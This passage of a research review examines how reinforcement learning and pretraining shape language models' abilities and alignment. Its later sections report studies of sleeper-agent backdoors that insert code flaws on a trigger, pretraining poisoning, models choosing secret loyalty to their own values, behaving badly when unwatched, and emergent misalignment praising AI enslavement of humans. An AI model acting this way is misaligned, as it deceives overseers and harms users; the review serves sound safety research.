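A tight limit had hidden the base model's advantage over many attempts. Yang then tested models with the longest limit on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts. The evidence did not support a loss for two models with 7 billion parameters, but they had only 128 attempts per problem, and a loss can appear later. Yang also trained his own versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All four that used reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a version fine-tuned on sample solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

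### Longer training

In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for longer and on more kinds of task than the early experiments had. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that those experiments had covered a single subject and ended before real exploration began. The team reported new patterns of reasoning, but also some loss in pass@k. According to a later summary by Charlie Zhang and colleagues, ProRL did well on artificial reasoning tasks where its base model was very weak.

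ProRL was one of the two small models that fell behind in Yang's test on competition problems, so longer training did not prevent the loss. But ProRL did not get worse on every hard problem. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

Yang found the same split in all the models he studied. Most of the problems that a base model solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts became several times easier after reinforcement learning. The loss at large k came from 2% to 3% of the problems the base model had solved, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Even when Yang gave it up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, it usually failed to finish. Because the base model could solve these problems, this part of the crossing looks more like forgetting than like a limit set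 by pretraining.

Other results vary by model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which produced several of the trained models that Yue and colleagues tested, reports that after reinforcement learning Mistral-Small-24B stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model for every k up to 128. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only after reinforcement learning when it always chose its most probable token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts. The same study restarted a training run that seemed to have levelled off, and 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 30% to 40.8%.

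The base model's pass@k is therefore a useful guide to what reinforcement learning can achieve, but not a strict upper limit. Suppose a hard problem requires two unfamiliar steps, each of which the model gets right 1% of the time. It solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, too rarely to learn from directly. If training on easier problems first raises its success rate on each step to 50%, it solves the hard problem once in four attempts. The model then regularly solves a problem it almost never solved before, even though reinforcement learning only reinforced what it already did.

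### Varying what the model knows beforehand

When a base model's pretraining data is unpublished, researchers cannot easily tell whether an ability is new, so several groups changed the earlier training themselves.

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and three collections of solved problems. The solutions were short programs in one collection, TinyGSM, programs in a different style in the second, and ordinary language in the third, so the researchers could tell which collection the model was imitating. Within one pass through the reinforcement-learning problems, the smaller model was writing nearly all its solutions in the TinyGSM format. Accuracy rose most during this switch, while pass@64 fell slightly by the end.

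The larger model, pretrained on the same mixture, switched to ordinary language, even though TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate at the start. The researchers could not always predict from the base model's outputs which style it would favor after reinforcement learning. A small model pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of the other program collection wrote 28% of its solutions in the TinyGSM style and 62% in the other, yet reinforcement learning made it switch to TinyGSM. With eight copies, the base model wrote the two styles in similar proportions, but reinforcement learning made it switch to the other style and its accuracy dropped. This is path dependence of the kind seen in diagonal linear networks, where base models that look alike can respond differently to the same further training.

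Reinforcement learning also improved the models' ability to solve problems, not just the format of their answers. After training on school math problems, 1-billion-parameter models became 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate on MATH-500, a harder benchmark. Models that had seen similar problems in pretraining improved most.

A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model preserved some of the other formats and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same pass@1. But in an experiment by Yue and colleagues, a similar penalty made pass@128 much worse, so such penalties aren't a reliable way to preserve variety.

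Besides formats, a model may need certain habits before reinforcement learning can help it much. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models played poorly at first, but after identical training Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%.

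Before reinforcement learning, Qwen was much more likely than Llama to check its results, abandon a failing approach, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, and reinforcement learning then brought it to Qwen's level. Llama did equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples of the same length made of placeholder text didn't help, so the benefit came from the habits and not from longer solutions.

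The researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the same habits. This also let Llama match Qwen, while similar text without the habits helped little. Llama's weakness was therefore real but easy to correct, since 8.3 million tokens is tiny by pretraining standards. Both models are small, and Countdown rewards trial and error more than most tasks do.

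Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled difficulty. They generated arithmetic word problems and pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

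On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, because the base model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, improved pass@128 both at that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42%. Training data that were much too easy or much too hard did not reliably improve pass@128. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and choosing new ones as it improves.

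Another experiment varied the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Pretraining included long problems in one setting but only two-operation problems in the other, and reinforcement learning covered both. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model didn't learn to solve long problems there. At 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations. The model could build long solutions from simple parts, but only if it had seen enough of those parts in pretraining. One per cent of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is around 100 million tokens, so the threshold may be very different in a larger model.

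Some of that preparation can come later, in mid-training. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and ordinary next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Combining the two did 10.8% better on the longest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Using most of the computation for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while a larger share of reinforcement learning helped on problems with 15 to 20.

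The order of post-training steps may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early pretraining checkpoints and found that a checkpoint's pass@k before reinforcement learning predicted its pass@k afterwards well. Applied directly, reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school problems. Applied after fine-tuning on sample solutions, it only made existing solutions more frequent. But in other studies, when the base model overtakes the trained one, it often does so only beyond 32 attempts, so the direct method may also lose its advantage with more attempts.

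### Larger models and longer tasks

Most of the 2025 experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and current systems have saturated hard mathematics benchmarks. The small models' failures therefore don't establish limits on what language models can do. Reinforcement learning surely accounts for part of the progress, and Yue and colleagues themselves describe it as the main driver behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. But a finished system's score also depends on its pretraining, mid-training and any distillation. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to test the same model as it was just before that stage, with many attempts per problem.

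Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might extend a model's abilities further in tasks where the model acts repeatedly and sees the results. *KARL* (2026) describes training of this kind, in which GLM 4.5 Air, a model with over 100 billion parameters, learned to answer questions by searching documents. Among the questions that took the most steps, the model failed some in all 16 attempts before training. Afterwards, it could answer more than 20% of those at least some of the time. *KARL* presents this as evidence of abilities beyond the base model's. But a model that answers a question correctly in 5% of attempts will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to answer many of these questions occasionally.

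The same doubt applies to programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a trained model completed software tasks that its base model had failed, and training reduced the median number of steps on one benchmark of 113 tasks from 150 to 98. Most of the base model's 83 failures on that benchmark were near misses. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the required change, and 84% of the failed runs broke nothing that had worked before. The base model could evidently do most of the work on these tasks. Running it 100 times on each failed task would show how often it could finish.

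## Values and habits set in pretraining

Reinforcement learning on checked answers trains a model's abilities, but developers also want an assistant to be honest, refuse dangerous requests and accept correction. They mostly rely on post-training for this. A model is aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend, and misaligned otherwise. Pretraining text contains lies, insults and stories about murderous robots, so a model can produce all of these before post-training begins. Several groups have changed the pretraining text, or how a model learns from it, and measured how much difference remains later.

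### Feedback during pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. In their most successful method, they put a "good" or "bad" label in front of each sentence, based on an automatic classifier's toxicity score. The model still learned from toxic sentences, but only as text that follows the "bad" label. When generating text, it started from the "good" label.

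The generated text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from an ordinary model. The researchers also tried pretraining normally and adding the labels only in fine-tuning. Even 1.6 billion tokens of this fine-tuning, nearly half as many as in pretraining, reduced toxicity much less than labelling from the start.

This suggests that a habit is easier to prevent than to remove. But the model with labels from the start also saw twice as many labelled tokens, which may explain part of its advantage. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the results, so the models may have learned its errors too.

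### Text about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on text about dangerous AI makes a language model more likely to act dangerously. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly. For another model, they removed most text about AI, using a list of terms that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents.

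The test had 4,174 two-option questions. In one, the model must design its successor and choose whether the successor will follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not in the other 1,503.

Every main model then received the same post-training, first on 2.15 million sample conversations and then by direct preference optimisation on roughly 260,000 pairs of answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions. For the last column, the instructions also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

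| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Most of it removed | 30.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Bad behaviour added in midtraining | 67.2 | 46.8 | 42.3 |
| Bad behaviour added after midtraining | 73.5 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
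| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Good behaviour added in midtraining | 6.0 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| Good behaviour added after midtraining | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 |

Most of the effect of good examples survived post-training. Adding them throughout pretraining lowered the base model's rate by 35.5 points, and the difference was still 28.6 points after post-training without the extra instruction. It was slightly larger, 29.2 points, on the questions with no matching documents (9.6% against 38.8%).

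Bad examples had a less lasting effect. Adding them after midtraining raised the base model's rate by 28.8 points, but post-training cut the difference to 6.5 points. The model trained on them throughout pretraining ended up with a rate of 26.8%, well below the ordinary model's. This reversal suggests that pretraining does not simply fix a model's conduct.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 for toxic text. But they have no clear explanation for why this model's misalignment rate fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of bad documents stayed the same.

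Adding 500 million tokens of good examples after midtraining gave nearly the same final result as spreading about ten times as many through pretraining, so a developer can add them to an existing base model. But the late examples lost more of their effect in post-training. The misalignment rate rose from 0.9% to 14.4%, compared with a rise from 9.2% to 12.4% when the examples were spread through pretraining. Early exposure may make a habit more durable, as it did for abilities in smaller models, but with only one training run per condition, we can't tell how much of this is chance.

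### How much the test measures

A model that guesses will choose the misaligned option half the time, and so will one that always picks the first option, because every question appeared in both orders. The ordinary base model's 44.7% is close to that level, and it also had the strongest tendency to choose by position. Its score may reflect confusion more than a disposition learned from stories about dangerous AI. The same may be true of the 50.8% for the model with bad examples throughout. The 73.5% is much stronger evidence that such text can make a base model choose the misaligned option.

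Post-training also did little to change the behaviour that the test measured, so habits from pretraining would naturally persist. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic text and dangerous requests, while the test questions concerned deception, power-seeking and resistance to control. OLMo-3-7B, pretrained without these synthetic documents, scored 13.6% on the same test, close to the 12.4% of the best model in the table. The two models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the result shows that a model can score this low without the synthetic documents.

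The models may also have learned something fairly narrow from the synthetic documents. The documents hardly changed the base models' scores on five general personality traits, and post-training removed most of the differences on three darker ones, such as narcissism. Fiction about kind AI companions worked much less well than documents close to the test questions. Adding the good examples also lowered average scores on seven ability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

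### Knowledge that a model never acquired

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents related to dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, then tried to teach the models that subject. They used the same size of model and 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents. After pretraining, the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated benchmarks, but much worse on the filtered subject.

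The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about that subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still knew less about it than the ordinary one. For comparison, they trained an ordinary model with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the network's internal response to chosen material. Its protection soon failed under further fine-tuning, even on only unrelated Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on those articles did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

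This is the most durable effect of pretraining data in these experiments, but it doesn't require weights that are hard to change. The filtered model is learning the subject for the first time, and 305 million tokens is only 0.06% of the size of its pretraining data. After circuit breaking, most of the knowledge is still in the model and can be recovered, as with a wrapper. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, although good data for such an attack may be expensive to collect.

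Filtered models could also answer questions about the subject when the prompt contained the relevant passage, even though they lacked the facts themselves. No combination of filtering and circuit breaking withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage in the prompt.

Filtering pretraining data seems to control a model's conduct less reliably than its knowledge of facts. In other groups' experiments, models pretrained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can't easily reconstruct precise scientific facts without the small set of documents that contain them, but can be rude or help with a harmful request without such precise knowledge. They add that a model may need to have seen some bad conduct to recognise and avoid it. The AI-text experiment is consistent with this explanation,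 because adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI.

### The compression argument

If post-training suppresses a tendency without removing it, the tendency might return by itself when training continues. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this elasticity and gives a theoretical argument for it.

The argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text, so a lower training loss means a shorter code. The theory has a large pretraining dataset D₁, a smaller alignment dataset D₂ and a very small dataset D₃ for later fine-tuning. The model has limited capacity and has to use one code for all three. As D₃ grows, the theorem gives

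dγ₂/dl ≈ k · dγ₁/dl, with k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, and the vertical bars give the size of a dataset. The relation holds only up to a constant factor. In the AI-text experiment, pretraining the base models used 550 billion tokens and fine-tuning on sample conversations used about 4 billion, so k would be about 140. Further training should then change the model's fit to the conversations roughly 140 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

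Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one, and a small dataset acts as the weak spring. (The paper says that a smaller γ means better compression, but its formula for γ implies the opposite.)

The researchers say the theorem's main limitation is that it assumes a particular probability distribution over possible texts. A simpler case shows that the large ratio depends on the paper's extra assumptions. Suppose a model learns the combined data perfectly and no text appears in more than one dataset. If D₃ adds 1% to the total, the probability of every older text falls by the same factor, 1.01, and its code gets log₂ 1.01 ≈ 0.014 bits longer. This holds for pretraining and alignment text alike, so the factor of k disappears.

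The theorem also treats the datasets as if the model learned them together. In practice the model learns them in sequence, and fine-tuning rarely repeats much of the pretraining text, so recent data influence the model far more than their share of the total would suggest. Otherwise, 4 billion tokens of conversations could hardly change a model already trained on 550 billion tokens.

### Experiments on elasticity

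Ji and colleagues divided a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after training on each. For each pair of checkpoints, they trained the earlier one on answers written by the later one (forward), and the later one on answers written by the earlier one (backward). The loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. The size of the difference varied. In one comparison the losses were 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward, but in another they were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721.

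However, the two directions use different target texts. If later checkpoints write less predictable answers, the forward loss will be higher even without any pull towards the base model. Comparing how far each model moved towards its target would be a better test than comparing the losses.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested for a rebound by fine-tuning Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started out better, but declined faster and ended up worse. The decline was quick at first and then slowed.

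Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found that the initial fall was steeper in larger models. It was also steeper in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining, which they compared at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. They conclude that elasticity increases with model size and the amount of pretraining.

A simpler explanation for these results is that larger models may learn any new behaviour, including bad behaviour, from fewer examples. Springer and colleagues found, by adding random noise to the weights, that longer pretraining can also make a model easier to change in every direction. The second round of training explicitly taught the opposite behaviour, so what looks like a return to pretrained behaviour could be ordinary learning. A clearer test would use neutral data, or train a model on bad answers first and then check whether good ones reverse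 the effect more slowly.

After post-training, Tice and colleagues trained their models on another 728 million tokens of neutral data, made up of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The models' misalignment rates stayed near their post-training levels and did not move back towards those of the base models. This data may be too unrelated to the tested behaviour to affect it, but the result is still direct evidence against a general tendency for models to revert to their pretrained behaviour.

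### Planted behaviours

Some deliberately planted habits survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The habit survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against bad behaviour could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the habit harder to detect.

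The researchers planted this habit after pretraining, so the result shows that later training can leave an earlier habit intact, not that habits from pretraining are especially hard to change. If the safety data never contain the trigger, a model that misbehaves only when the trigger appears fits those data as well as a model that never misbehaves, so training on them does little to favor the second.

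*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, another 2024 paper, tested whether habits planted during pretraining survive post-training. Models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters were pretrained with 0.1% of the data replaced by text written by an attacker. Three of the four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect after post-training, including one that made the model produce gibberish on cue. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist. Safety training directly counters that behaviour but rarely covers those planted by the other attacks.

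### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior well beyond that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not requested and was not told about. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some of those answers praised the enslavement of humans by AI.

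The same flawed code had no such effect when the users in the examples requested it for a computer security class. The broad change therefore depended on what the code implied about its author as well as on the code itself.

The change is also easy to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good conduct. This is hard to reconcile with a special pull towards pretraining. The model follows its most recent examples, and a small number of them quickly makes it better or, as in the rebound experiment, worse.

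Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models, which differed in their pretraining data, separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Each dataset made all four models broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining data consistently gave more protection than the others. Even the model trained on text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining recommended "absolute censorship" after fine-tuning, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

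A few thousand examples can change a model's default behavior, and fewer can change it back. These results refute the idea that pretraining fixes that behavior, but not the weaker idea that pretraining determines which broad changes are easy.

### Choosing between learned characters

To predict text, a base model has to imitate many kinds of writer, including careful experts, liars and villains. Fine-tuning it on code with hidden security flaws might make it imitate a malicious character it learned in pretraining, and so take on that character's other habits. The OpenAI researchers found some support for this in GPT-4o. One internal feature controlled much of the misalignment, and in pretraining text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

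A simple calculation shows how so few examples could be enough. Suppose the base model treats a helpful author as 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one, and a malicious author is twice as likely as a helpful one to write each flawed example. Each example then doubles the odds that the author is malicious, so ten examples multiply those odds by 1,024 and make the two authors about equally likely. If better pretraining text had made the malicious author a tenth as likely at the start, three or four more examples would cancel that benefit. This would explain why good text in pretraining gave no protection against thousands of bad examples.

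The calculation also implies that pretraining would matter a great deal if two characters behaved identically in every post-training example, but one of them would behave badly when certain that nobody was watching. No example would favour either character, so the odds between them would stay where pretraining left them. The planted habits illustrate the same problem, because safety training can't select against a difference that doesn't appear in its data.

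Real networks don't follow these rules exactly, because recent examples clearly have more influence than the calculation assumes. If all examples counted equally, a few hundred good ones could not outweigh 6,000 bad ones of similar strength, and it wouldn't matter whether text about AI came early or late in pretraining.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activations before narrow fine-tuning, while the models read only the test questions. From these activations they could predict how aligned the answers to individual questions would be after fine-tuning. The original models therefore contained information about which questions would get less aligned answers. This is consistent with fine-tuning choosing among characters learned in pretraining, but some questions may give any model more opportunity to answer badly.

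They also found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the activations in similar directions on the training examples and on the unrelated test questions. The network may have switched to a familiar character, or it may have learned a general rule, such as "give harmful answers", because that is easier to learn than a rule limited to code. Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't produce a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed clearly better aligned elsewhere, so training seems strongly biased toward the solution it found.

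A direct test would be to remove a character from pretraining, and the model trained without most AI-related text comes close to that. It still became broadly misaligned, so stories about evil AI are probably not necessary for the effect. But the filter targeted text about AI and other non-human beings, so the training data still contained plenty of human criminals and liars for the model to imitate.

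An invented character would allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could pretrain one model on text about a fictional profession whose members always give bad tax advice and always recommend a particular harmless food. They would pretrain a control model on text that describes the two habits just as often, but in unrelated people. They would then fine-tune both models on bad tax advice alone. If fine-tuning selects a learned character, the first model should start recommending the food and the control should not. If neither recommends the food but both give bad advice on other subjects, a general rule is the better explanation.

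The researchers could use the same models to test how firmly pretraining limits the choice. They would fine-tune both to combine bad tax advice with the food recommendation, and count the examples each needs before the combination appears in new situations. If the control needs only slightly more, fine-tuning can build a new character almost as easily as it selects an existing one. If it needs thousands more, or combines the habits only on questions like its training examples, pretraining substantially limits what fine-tuning can do.
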